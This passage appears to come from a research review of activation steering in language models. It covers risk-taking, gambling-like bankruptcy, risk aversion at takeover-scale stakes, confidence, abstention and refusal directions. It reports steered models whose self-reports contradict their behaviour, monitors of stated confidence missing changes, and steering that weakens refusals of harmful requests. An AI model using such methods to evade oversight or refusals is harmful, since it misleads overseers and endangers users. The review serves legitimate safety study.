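The contrast between word lists and choices is unlikely to be peculiar to Gemma, or to result from comparing a regression with a simple difference in means, given the findings of Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They built risk vectors in nine ways, mostly by difference in means, for four open models from other families, and compared every effect with that of random vectors at the same strength. They steered the same layers whether the model was acting or answering questions about itself.

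Two standard laboratory games measured behaviour. In one, the player turns over cards for money until a bad card brings a loss. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon, and each pump adds money unless the balloon bursts. A personality test and a questionnaire about willingness to take risks measured self-description. An effect counted if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

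Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed the models' self-descriptions in 31 of 40 tests but changed how they played in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own play, for instance by subtracting the activations on boards where the model would turn few cards from those where it would turn many, changed play in all 16 tests. Their typical effect on play was 42 standard deviations, while their typical effect on self-description was no larger than a random vector could produce. Difference in means worked well on data from the model's own choices, so Zhu and colleagues' poor result with word lists probably came more from the words than from the method.

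A third kind of vector, built from instructions such as "take maximum risks" and "flip as many cards as possible", appeared to change both play and self-description. Such instructions also tell a model to choose large numbers, so the researchers constructed twelve directions for surface features like quantity and response format, and removed them from the vectors. The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on play, while the vectors built from the models' own play kept 74%. The play-based vectors therefore did more than make the models write larger numbers, unless their remaining effect came from a surface feature that the twelve directions missed.

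Even these vectors do not seem to represent a general appetite for risk. When the researchers built a vector on either the card game or the balloon game and tried it on the other, it kept 7% of its effect. In both games, the player decides how far to push their luck, so a general preference should have carried over much better. A vector built from laboratory gambles may therefore do little to an assistant that shops or invests, and a vector built from one company's task may need rebuilding for another's.

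This result is in some tension with the first study, in which one vector moved both choices and ratings. But the best layers for moving choices and ratings were 31 apart, and rating the danger of bungee jumping differs from reporting one's own willingness to jump. Kocielnik and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, which is closer to what a deployed control would do.

They also combined a vector that steers play with one that steers self-description the opposite way. Play and self-description moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. A model can take more risk while describing itself as more cautious, so asking a steered model how careful it is would be a poor way to check how it has been steered.

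### A readable direction that controls little

A direction can also track something relevant to risk without affecting decisions. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) compared paper losses, on investments still held, with realised losses, which the investor has settled. People tend to take more risk to win back a paper loss and less after a realised one. The researchers subtracted Gemma 3 4B's average activations on paper outcomes from those on realised outcomes, using 756 matched pairs of prompts. The resulting direction also separated the two cases on new prompts.

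Steering with it had almost no effect. On 648 prompts about casinos and investments, the median change in the model's wager was zero at every strength. On a scale that ran to 1,000, the average wager rose by about 12 Swiss francs at a strength of −50 and by about 7 at +50, whereas a working control should have moved it in opposite directions.

This null result may have occurred because the steering was too weak to change even the judgement it targeted. When the researchers asked the steered model directly whether an outcome was realised, the share of "realised" answers rose only from 14% to 20% at a strength of +100. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the distinction when it bets. It does show that good separation along a direction is no reason to expect that steering with it will be useful.

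### Models that can't stop betting

Testing a model on a single gamble doesn't show how it behaves after a loss, which matters in agents. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each and a slot machine with a 30% chance of returning three times the bet. Each dollar bet returns 90 cents on average, so the best policy is to stop at once. In one version every bet was $10, and in the other the model chose its own bet. The researchers tested each version with 32 prompts. They also ran an investment game with three gambles that lose money on average, with and without telling the model to set itself a target. The table gives the share of games that ended in bankruptcy.

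| Model | Slot machine, $10 bets | Slot machine, model picks bet | Investments, no target | Investments, own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

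These are older and mostly small models, and the rates would probably be different in current ones, but the pattern of causes is still informative. Part of the slot-machine effect could come from larger bets, so the researchers tested each betting freedom separately in Llama. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when its stake was fixed at $70, 5% when it could choose a stake once and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose again each round. Raising the limit from $70 to the whole balance did not increase the rate further, so the jump came from letting the model change its bet after a loss.

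Bankruptcy alone is therefore a poor measure of risk appetite, because it also depends on how long a model keeps playing. The investment game gives a cleaner measure because its most and least variable gambles have the same expected loss, so a model that switches from the least to the most variable accepts more variance for no gain in expected return. Across the six models, 26% to 32% of choices went to the most variable gamble under the prompts without a target, and 38% to 42% under those with one. Gemma 2 9B, the model whose choices Zhu and colleagues steered, was an exception, picking that gamble less than 1% of the time with or without a target. An instruction to maximise reward, without a target, did not raise bankruptcy in this game.

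When told to set a target, some models raised it during play in almost half of the games. A human gambler who did this would seem to have a problem with self-control, but the researchers use "addiction-like" only to describe the behaviour and make no claim about craving.

#### Reading a bet and changing it

In the current version of the study, from 2026, the researchers looked for this behaviour inside Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They selected the 200 features from published sparse autoencoders at layer 22 that best predicted what share of its balance the model was about to bet, after allowing for the balance and the round. On the slot machine, these features explained 17% of the remaining variation in the share bet by Gemma and 11% in the share bet by Llama. A rule fitted on one game predicted bets on another less accurately than guessing the average.

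Steering the model along the direction that this prediction relied on did not change its bets. Lee and colleagues then built a different direction from the model's own play. They scored each round by how boldly the model bet compared with its usual bet at the same balance and stage of the game. The direction was the average activation in the boldest quarter of rounds minus the average in the most cautious quarter. Adding it to six neighbouring layers raised the share of the balance that both models bet by more than adding random vectors of the same size did.

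Projecting the direction out lowered the share by 3.7 percentage points in Gemma and 5.2 in Llama, but letting models choose their own bets had raised the average share across the six models by 19 points. The direction therefore contributes to bold betting but doesn't account for most of it. The researchers picked the six layers where this worked best, so an independent test might find a smaller effect.

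Because the games lose money on average, the size of a bet doesn't distinguish a preference for risk from a mistaken estimate of the odds. A larger bet could come from a preference for variance or from an expectation that a win is due. The steering direction controls how much the model bets, but the reason for the bet is still unknown.

Transfer between games was better here than in the card and balloon experiments, though still incomplete. In Gemma, steering had the predicted effect in seven of ten combinations of direction and game, one short of the eight the researchers had set in advance as a pass. Bets also rose more steeply with steering strength when the prompt told Gemma to set itself a target. An operator who tuned the strength under one prompt could therefore get a different level of risk-taking after the prompt was edited.

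### From $100 to astronomical stakes

The hardest test of generalisation is RiskAverseOOD, the benchmark of "cooperate", "rebel" and "steal" options that Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. It is built on CARA preferences with α = 0.01. Researchers may train a model only on gambles with prizes of up to $100, and they then test it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The test prompt includes an instruction to read these sums as quantities of resources. This imitates the gap in stakes between affordable training and a real chance of takeover, which worries Thornley and MacAskill.

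Unsteered Qwen3-8B chose the safe "cooperate" option in about 2% of the astronomical cases. The interventions raised this as follows:

| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers | 70% |

A direction found on small gambles changed the model's choices at stakes that were absent from the exercise. But the steered model still rejected the safe option in 61% of cases, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is consistent enough to serve as a failsafe.

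The steering result also looks less settled than the others. A workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that steering performed poorly on Qwen and Gemma and better on Llama. Its figures for supervised fine-tuning (65%) and DPO (46%) are within six points of those above. Steering seems to depend more on the details of the set-up than training does.

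One possible reason for the gap is that steering adds the same vector to every gamble, whereas the target behaviour depends on the amounts. An agent with α = 0.01 takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, but it takes a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. A constant push towards safety would help with the first choice and hurt with the second. A constant push can be enough when the target is simply to be risky or safe. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* finds that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on 288 multiple-choice questions, each with a risky and a safe option, worked mostly by adding what amounts to a steering vector. The fine-tuned model also described its own attitude to risk correctly. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, steering with vectors built from the models' own play did not achieve this.

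The rate of safe choices at astronomical stakes cannot show whether a model is too cautious. A model that always picked the option with the best chance of winning would score almost perfectly there, because the target agent makes nearly the same choices at such stakes, but it would fail every "steal" item. The 39% could reflect a utility curve of roughly the right shape or just a bias towards high probabilities. A steering result on this benchmark cannot be called a calibrated preference unless the steal rate is also reported.

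The workshop abstract also reports that the learned risk aversion partly carries over to computing time, lives saved and money for a user. This is a success as a test of generalisation, but Thornley and MacAskill want the caution limited to the AI's own resources. A model that chose to save a few lives for certain over a good chance of saving many would be applying risk aversion to the wrong kind of choice.

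Changing the question format gives the clearest evidence that some of these models had learned a habit of answering rather than a preference. Dhoot and colleagues trained models towards a risk-averse character and compared this with the benchmark's other training methods, but not with steering. They embedded the decision in a longer document, replaced percentages with words such as "likely", or had the model act through a tool. With these changes, the methods trained on the benchmark's own questions averaged 46% to 57% correct choices on two Qwen models, though on two Gemma models they did as well as character training or better. When they removed the list of options and let the model divide a budget freely, the benchmark-trained models often put all of it on the gamble. An agent with CARA preferences would have staked the same limited sum however large the budget was.

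## Steering confidence and the willingness to answer

A vector that makes a model say "I don't know" less often may have raised the model's confidence or lowered the confidence it requires before answering. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed an experiment to separate the two effects and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

The experiment's four phases use the same multiple-choice questions. In Phase 1 the model has to pick one of four answers, and the researchers measure its confidence. In Phase 2 it may also abstain. In Phase 3 the researchers steer the model while it makes that choice, and in Phase 4 they tell it how confident it must be before it answers.

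### Measuring confidence before the model can abstain

The researchers took the questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and converted them to multiple choice. In Phase 1, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of 1,000 such questions correctly.

A model's raw probabilities are usually too extreme to use as a measure of confidence. The researchers corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They used 1,000 separate questions to choose a constant that would make confidence match accuracy. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o, which would turn a 98% preference between two answers into 72%, and 29.3 for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. Scaling never changes which answer is most probable.

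Phase 2 added a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt said it was "better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, though every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%.

The researchers then tested whether confidence from Phase 1, when abstaining was impossible, predicted which questions the model would decline in Phase 2. Their two-stage model can be written as

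P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T)/τ))

Here C is confidence, T is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and τ sets how gradually abstention falls as confidence rises. For GPT-4o, T was about 77% and τ about 20 points. With these values, it would abstain 27% of the time at 97% confidence and 73% of the time at 57%. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of the other predictors, which included the question's difficulty, topic and wording, and the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia.

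The 77% threshold depends on which other predictors the fit includes. The coefficients that the paper lists for a fit on confidence alone put it at about 56%. The 77% threshold also reflects the cautious prompt. By the c/(1 + c) rule, it suits an operator for whom a wrong answer does 3.3 times as much harm as a right one does good, but nobody had told GPT-4o how harmful an error would be. With the same prompt, the implicit threshold was 38% for Gemma 3 27B, 68% for Qwen's 80-billion-parameter model and 74% for DeepSeek's model, so switching models will probably change the threshold too.

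### Telling the model what threshold to use

In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently, answer if the rating was above a stated threshold, and otherwise abstain. The researchers varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions it declined. This suggests that the instruction changed the model's rule for abstaining but left its underlying confidence mostly unchanged.

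However, GPT-4o did not follow the stated confidence threshold closely. When told to answer if it was more than 46% confident, it still withheld half of the answers it was 80% confident in. At a threshold of 60%, it would withhold most of them.

The same wording hardly affected Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma did respond to the threshold with that wording, but an operator shouldn't assume that it will follow such an instruction, especially as Moon found that small open models nearly ignored stated thresholds.

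The researchers also measured GPT-4o's confidence during Phase 4 itself, with the threshold in the prompt and the abstention option available. That confidence correlated strongly with abstention (−0.91), while the stated threshold had little relation to it (0.11). With Phase 1 confidence instead, the correlations were −0.69 for confidence and 0.63 for the threshold. So the instruction had already changed the answer probabilities in Phase 4. This matters for interpreting the steering experiment, because confidence measured in the same run as the decision partly reflects the decision rule.

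### Steering Gemma 3 27B

To build the vector, Kumaran and colleagues started with Phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For each question, they computed a margin, the calibrated probability of the best real answer minus the probability of abstaining. They took the 75 questions with the highest margins and the 75 with the lowest, then chose 25 from each group, balancing how often the model picked option 1, 2, 3 or 4. Without this balance, the vector could have encoded a preference for a particular option number.

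In the high-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstention had 0.12. In the low-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. The researchers scaled it to 3% of the typical length of the activations at each layer, multiplied it by factors from -2 to 2, and tested it on 500 other questions.

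Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. Abstention changed steadily between these settings. This is a large effect for a vector built from 50 examples, with a length at most 6% that of the activations it was added to.

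Accuracy on the answered questions moved much less. It was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high one.

#### Did the confidence change, or the rule?

The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the vector's effect came through each of two intermediate changes. The first was a shift in confidence, defined as the rise in the best real answer's probability minus the rise in the abstention option's. The second was a change in the abstention rule, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same confidence. They attributed 67% of the effect to the shift in confidence and 26% to the change in the rule. There was also a direct effect, and the parts do not sum exactly to the total on the scale used. When the researchers adjusted for question difficulty, the share attributed to confidence rose to 71%.

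The 67% is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma gave whichever option was most probable, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than the best real answer. The analysis measured "confidence" as the change in the gap between those two options. Any vector that reduced abstention would therefore change the gap, including one that just made the model less likely to write "5". The problem also appears in Phase 4, where an instruction about the rule changed the confidence measured in the same run.

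The experiment shows that a vector can control how often Gemma answers, but only suggests that it does so by changing confidence. Steering the model in Phase 1, where it can't abstain, would be more informative because it would show whether the model's confidence in its chosen answer rises.

### What the extra answers cost

An operator needs to know whether the extra answers are worth having. At the low-confidence extreme Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions, and 59.2% of those answers were right, which makes 19.8% of all questions right and 13.7% wrong. At the high-confidence extreme it answered 93%, of which 53.7% were right, making 49.9% right and 43.1% wrong. Moving from one extreme to the other therefore adds 30.1 right answers and 29.4 wrong ones per 100 questions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs c, the move pays only when

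30.1 − 29.4c > 0

that is, when a wrong answer costs less than about 1.02 times what a right one gains.

The boost looks less beneficial when compared with the unsteered model. The table gives points per 100 questions at three values of c. The unsteered row uses Gemma's Phase 2 results on the full 1,000 questions.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
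| Strongest push towards low confidence | 19.8 | 13.7 | 66.5 | 13 | 6 | −21 |
| No steering | 41.6 | 31.2 | 27.2 | 26 | 10 | −52 |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 49.9 | 43.1 | 7.0 | 28 | 7 | −79 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the unsteered model, the high-confidence setting adds 8.3 right answers and 11.9 wrong ones, so it is worth using only if c is below about 0.70. The low-confidence setting is the best of the four choices only when c is between about 1.24 and 1.45. Below that range the unsteered model does better, and above it never answering is better. The game developer with c = 0.25 would gain from the high-confidence setting, while the pharmacy with c = 19 would do better never to answer than to use any setting in the table. These break-even points are approximate because the steered results come from half the questions, and a milder steering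 strength might do slightly better.

The vector changes how many questions Gemma answers but does little to select the ones it would answer correctly. At 33.5% coverage, steering gave 59.2% accuracy, compared with about 57% if the unsteered model's answers were withheld at random. The selection was poor because Gemma's calibrated confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.63 where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o's confidence scored 0.75, so a comparable vector might work better in a model like that.

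### Why a boost to confidence causes overcommitment

A fixed steering vector contains no facts about the question the model is answering. Suppose a vector adds 25 points to a model's confidence on every question, and the model answers when its confidence is above 75%, as it should when a wrong answer loses three points (c = 3) and a right one earns one. On a question where its chance of being right is 55%, its confidence is now 80%, so it answers. With an 80% chance of being right, the answer would score 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average. With the true 55% chance, it scores 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.8 points, so the model has overcommitted even though it followed its rule correctly.

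This boost affects the decision to answer in the same way as lowering the threshold to 50%, which would be right if c were 1. Raising confidence can therefore help a model that abstains too much. DeepSeek's model may be one such model, since it abstained on 82% of the Phase 2 questions and was right on 77% of those it answered. But unlike a lower threshold, the boost also distorts the model's confidence. An agent that uses this confidence to decide whether to check a fact or ask its user would act on 80% when its actual chance of being right is 55%.

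The vector in the Gemma experiment had no obvious way to add knowledge. Both sides of the contrast contained only correct answers, so the contrast didn't distinguish right from wrong. The activations at the steered token also held little unused knowledge for a vector to bring out. A classifier trained on those activations to predict whether Gemma would be right scored only 0.59.

### Steering the confidence a model states

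Users usually see only the confidence a model states in words or numbers, and a vector can change this too. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to rate from 0 to 100 their confidence that they could answer a question, without answering it. To build a vector, they paired each question with 11 different notes that encouraged anything from very low to very high ratings. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model gave a rating below 25 from the average when it gave one above 75, so that the effects of topic and difficulty largely cancelled out.

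The table gives the average stated confidence at each strength. A strength of 1 would add a vector as long as the average activation. "Base" models have had no training to follow instructions.

| Model and questions | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base, maths | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, trivia | 45.5 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 65.0 | 67.8 |
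| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, vector from the base model | 11.4 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 95.8 |

In the first row, confidence changes almost linearly with steering strength. A vector built only on maths questions also moved confidence steadily on general knowledge and trivia, so the direction isn't specific to maths. But the same strength has very different effects in different models. In the Instruct model, the kind that companies deploy, changing the strength from −0.25 to −0.5 lowered stated confidence by 47 points, while confidence varied by only ten points between −0.25 and 0.75. An operator who wanted this model to state about 60% would be working in a range where small changes in strength have large effects. A vector built from the Instruct model's own activations might give finer control.

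These strengths are also more than ten times those used on Gemma, relative to the activations. The main test could not show whether steering harmed the models' answers, because the models only stated a number. Miao and Ungar also steered models that had to give a confidence rating and solve the problem in one response. The more the steering moved the stated confidence, the more accuracy fell.

A simpler explanation for such results is that the vector makes the model write large numbers or agree with whatever it is asked. Two other experiments make this less likely. In *The Value Axis* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3 a set of 400 partial solutions to competition maths problems and asked whether the answer would probably be correct. Steering towards confidence raised the share of "yes" answers but lowered it when they reversed the question, so the vector was not just pushing the model towards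 "yes". In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) built their vector from ratings on a scale of 0 to 9 and found it robust to using a scale of 1 to 100 or the words "low", "medium" and "high".

### Where the stated confidence comes from

A model could work out its confidence while it is answering or only when someone asks for it. The timing determines which token to steer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a question, its own earlier answer and a request for a confidence rating. They steered one token at a time.

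Steering worked at the line break just after the answer, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. It also worked at the last token before the rating, but in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token following the line break. Information moves only forwards through the text, so the activation at the line break can't reflect the later request for a rating. Gemma therefore seems to compute its confidence as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later.

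Swapping activations between questions supports this. When the researchers copied the activation at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the high rating fell, though its question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two questions with high ratings didn't have this effect. Stopping the last token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer changed no more ratings than a control did. Blocking that token's access to the line break changed about twice as many ratings with a short prompt, but made no difference with a longer one, perhaps because the information could pass through other tokens.

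However, steering at the token just before the answer, where the abstention vector worked in the same model, did not change the stated confidence. The two experiments used different vectors, so the comparison isn't exact, but an operator could probably make Gemma answer far more questions without a matching change in its stated confidence. Someone who monitored only the stated confidence might then not notice that Gemma was answering more.

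### Being confident and being right

Miao and Ungar also looked for a direction that tracks whether a model will be right. They had each model answer every question 50 times to measure its success rate on each question, then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activation values, to predict that rate before the model began its answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output correlated with the success rate at 0.80. Qwen's activations thus held much more information about correctness than the classifier found in Gemma's, perhaps because hard maths problems are easier to identify than obscure facts one has wrong.

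They fitted another probe to predict stated confidence and compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. If the two directions are independent, moving along the stated-confidence direction will change the model's stated confidence without using the information in its activations about its chance of being right.

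The independence isn't absolute. Two fitted probes can point in different directions while using related information, and these two came from different prompts. Miao and Ungar also compared directions found by difference in means. The similarity reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating. It fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, so the activations linked to high ratings were partly those linked to wrong answers. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the model gave its rating before it had written any reasoning that could interfere. The cause must be something about being given both tasks at once.

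Kumaran reached a similar conclusion with a different method. He removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with calibrated internal confidence. The remainder still predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer, but it predicted whether the answer was right little better than chance. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model later abstained. Raising stated confidence this way could therefore make a model sound surer and commit to more of its answers, with no reason to expect more of them to be right.

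### Confidence and rechecking in reasoning models

Models that reason at length can also hold back by rechecking an answer before committing to it. Cheng and colleagues studied three such models with 32 billion parameters. The models typically proposed an answer about eight times before finishing, but in 84% to 89% of responses they proposed the same answer each time, so every proposal after the first was a recheck.

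The researchers added the stated-confidence vector at the end of each proposal. Steering towards confidence lowered the probability that the next word was one like "Wait" or "Hmm" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and steering away from it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. A vector built from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones was about as effective at this, but it barely changed stated confidence. On the scale of 0 to 9, it moved the rating of one model, Olmo 3, by about half a point in either direction, whereas the confidence vector lowered it by 3.5 points and raised it by 1.2.

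With the confidence vector kept on for the rest of the response, the models made about four fewer proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. This is useful to a company that pays per token. But accuracy fell only slightly because rechecking seldom changed the answer in these tests. In tasks where rechecking often catches errors, the same vector could make a model commit to mistakes it would otherwise have corrected. A tester would need to measure accuracy separately on the responses in which the unsteered model changes its answer.

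### Steering towards better calibration

Most unsteered models overstate their confidence, so lowering it should make it more accurate. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, tested this on two 3-billion-parameter models. They took questions that a model had confidently answered wrongly, replaced its answer in the prompt with the right one, and asked for its confidence again. They kept the cases where confidence fell sharply, which were those where the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. Much of the difference came from a small set of attention heads and MLPs, mostly in the middle and later layers. For each of the top ten components, they took the average activation with the wrong answer and subtracted the average with the right one. They then subtracted a multiple of the resulting vector whenever the model rated its confidence.

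The table shows the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Calibration error is in percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both measures.

| Strength | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, calibration error | 49.2 | 24.5 | 16.6 | 11.1 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.0 |
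| Llama 3.2 3B, calibration error | 57.0 | 33.8 | 19.6 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Brier score | 0.495 | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.146 | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.163 |

Calibration was best at a steering strength of 0.5 or 0.6. At higher strengths it got worse in Qwen and levelled off in Llama. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the best settings cut calibration error by only about 33% in Qwen and 57% in Llama. An operator therefore can't assume that a strength tuned on one kind of question will work as well on another.

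Llama's results also show how calibration error can mislead. Between the 0.5 and 0.6 settings, its calibration error fell from 6.3 to 2.0, but its Brier score got worse. A model that was right 20% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 20% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, which is about where Llama ended up. Replacing the ten components' activations with fixed averages, which removes any variation between questions, gave almost the same two scores. The stronger settings may therefore have made Llama's confidence low and nearly uniform, which would match its accuracy better on average but be useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

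This kind of average correction doesn't require steering. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a simple mapping from each stated confidence level to the accuracy observed at that level, which cut calibration error from 16–27 points to about 3 or less. The mapping didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence, so stated confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

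Improving that separation requires a correction that differs between questions. Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of being right on each question. They then looked up the steering strength that had produced that level of confidence on average in earlier tests, and applied it while the model stated its confidence. On maths questions, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

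The model solved the problem in a separate run without steering, which avoided the loss of accuracy seen when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same run. This requires an extra run for the confidence rating, and the figures above are averages of 50 ratings per question. The probe provides the useful information in this method, and steering only makes the model's stated confidence reflect it. An operator who can show users the probe's estimate directly, or use it to decide which answers to withhold, would get most of the benefit without steering.

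## Steering refusal and "I don't know"

Suppose the pharmacy's helpline says "I don't know" too often, and the operator subtracts a steering vector to make it answer more. If the model has a separate mechanism for each reason to hold back, only "I don't know" will become rarer. If it uses one mechanism for every reason, the helpline will also become more willing to help a caller who wants to poison someone. The evidence, most of it from 2026, suggests that models represent these reasons partly separately, but that steering along one usually shifts the others too.

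### A direction for each ground

Itai and colleagues built three directions in Qwen3-4B, one each for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harm. Each direction came from 64 pairs of prompts that share a template and differ in one slot. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" becomes ambiguous without the year, because more than one film has that name. For missing knowledge, an invented name replaces a real one. For harm, one prompt asks for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock and the other asks for a tutorial on drafting a meal plan.

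For each ground, the researchers took the difference in means at the last token of the prompt and scaled it to length one. They added or subtracted a multiple of this vector at one layer at a time and tested the effect on 128 new pairs. A multiplier of 16 changed abstention most while leaving the text largely intact. At 32, more than 10% of replies broke down into repetition or similar failures.

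Steering worked in the middle layers, using separate directions for harmful requests, ambiguous questions and questions about invented things. Subtracting each direction made the model abstain less often on the matching kind of prompt. Adding the matching direction made it abstain more often on ambiguous questions and questions about invented things, but refusals of harmful requests could not increase because the unsteered model already refused all of them. Adding any of the three directions also made the model withhold more answers that it should have given.

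In one example, the question was when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. The unsteered model answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, the model noted in its reasoning that "the bill" could mean several pieces of legislation and asked the user which one. An operator would want this behaviour, but the experiment can't show how often it happens, because a language model judged only whether each reply was an abstention, not whether the answers were right or the clarifying questions sensible.

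### Why matched pairs work better

Directions from matched pairs shifted abstention more than directions from unrelated datasets on every ground, and simple geometry can explain much of the gap. Suppose two datasets differ by 3 units along a direction for abstention and by 4 units along an unrelated direction for writing style. The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Adding 16 units of this direction moves the model 9.6 units towards abstaining and 12.8 towards a different style. If matched pairs remove the difference in style, all 16 units go towards abstaining. The operator then gets a stronger effect at the same steering strength, with less unrelated change that could damage the text.

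*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found such contamination in Qwen3-1.7B. The plain difference in means between questions the model declined and questions it got wrong also reflected the questions' topics and how recent their subjects were. A trained classifier avoided most of this and predicted abstention very well, but it was largely detecting that the model was about to write "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", the phrase that opened nearly all of the model's refusals.

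The advantage of matched pairs may be smaller in practice than in this comparison, because Itai and colleagues tested both kinds of direction on matched pairs and only one kind was built from such pairs. The two sides of the harm pairs differ in topic as well as harmfulness, since one is about burglary and the other about meals.

### How steering spills over

Each direction also affected some of the other grounds for not answering. The researchers asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The unsteered model said it didn't recall the character. When they subtracted the harm direction, an edit meant to reduce refusals of harmful requests, the model named an actress it had made up.

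The harm and missing-knowledge directions each changed abstention on both of the other grounds. The ambiguity direction changed abstention on missing knowledge but not on harm. This is a problem for the helpline, because its operator would naturally subtract the missing-knowledge vector, which can also weaken refusals of harmful requests. Itai and colleagues warn about this risk.

The directions overlap enough to make this plausible. Cosine similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. All three are larger than expected by chance, since two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. At a similarity of 0.19, adding 16 units of the missing-knowledge direction also moves the model about 3 units along the harm direction, and some of the directions had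 a visible effect at strengths that small.

A fourth ground for abstaining, a passage that doesn't contain the answer, shows how general such a direction can be. This is the usual situation for an assistant that answers from a store of documents. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) computed candidate directions in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B and kept those that most increased abstention when added. Adding the chosen direction at sufficient strength made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage didn't contain the answer.

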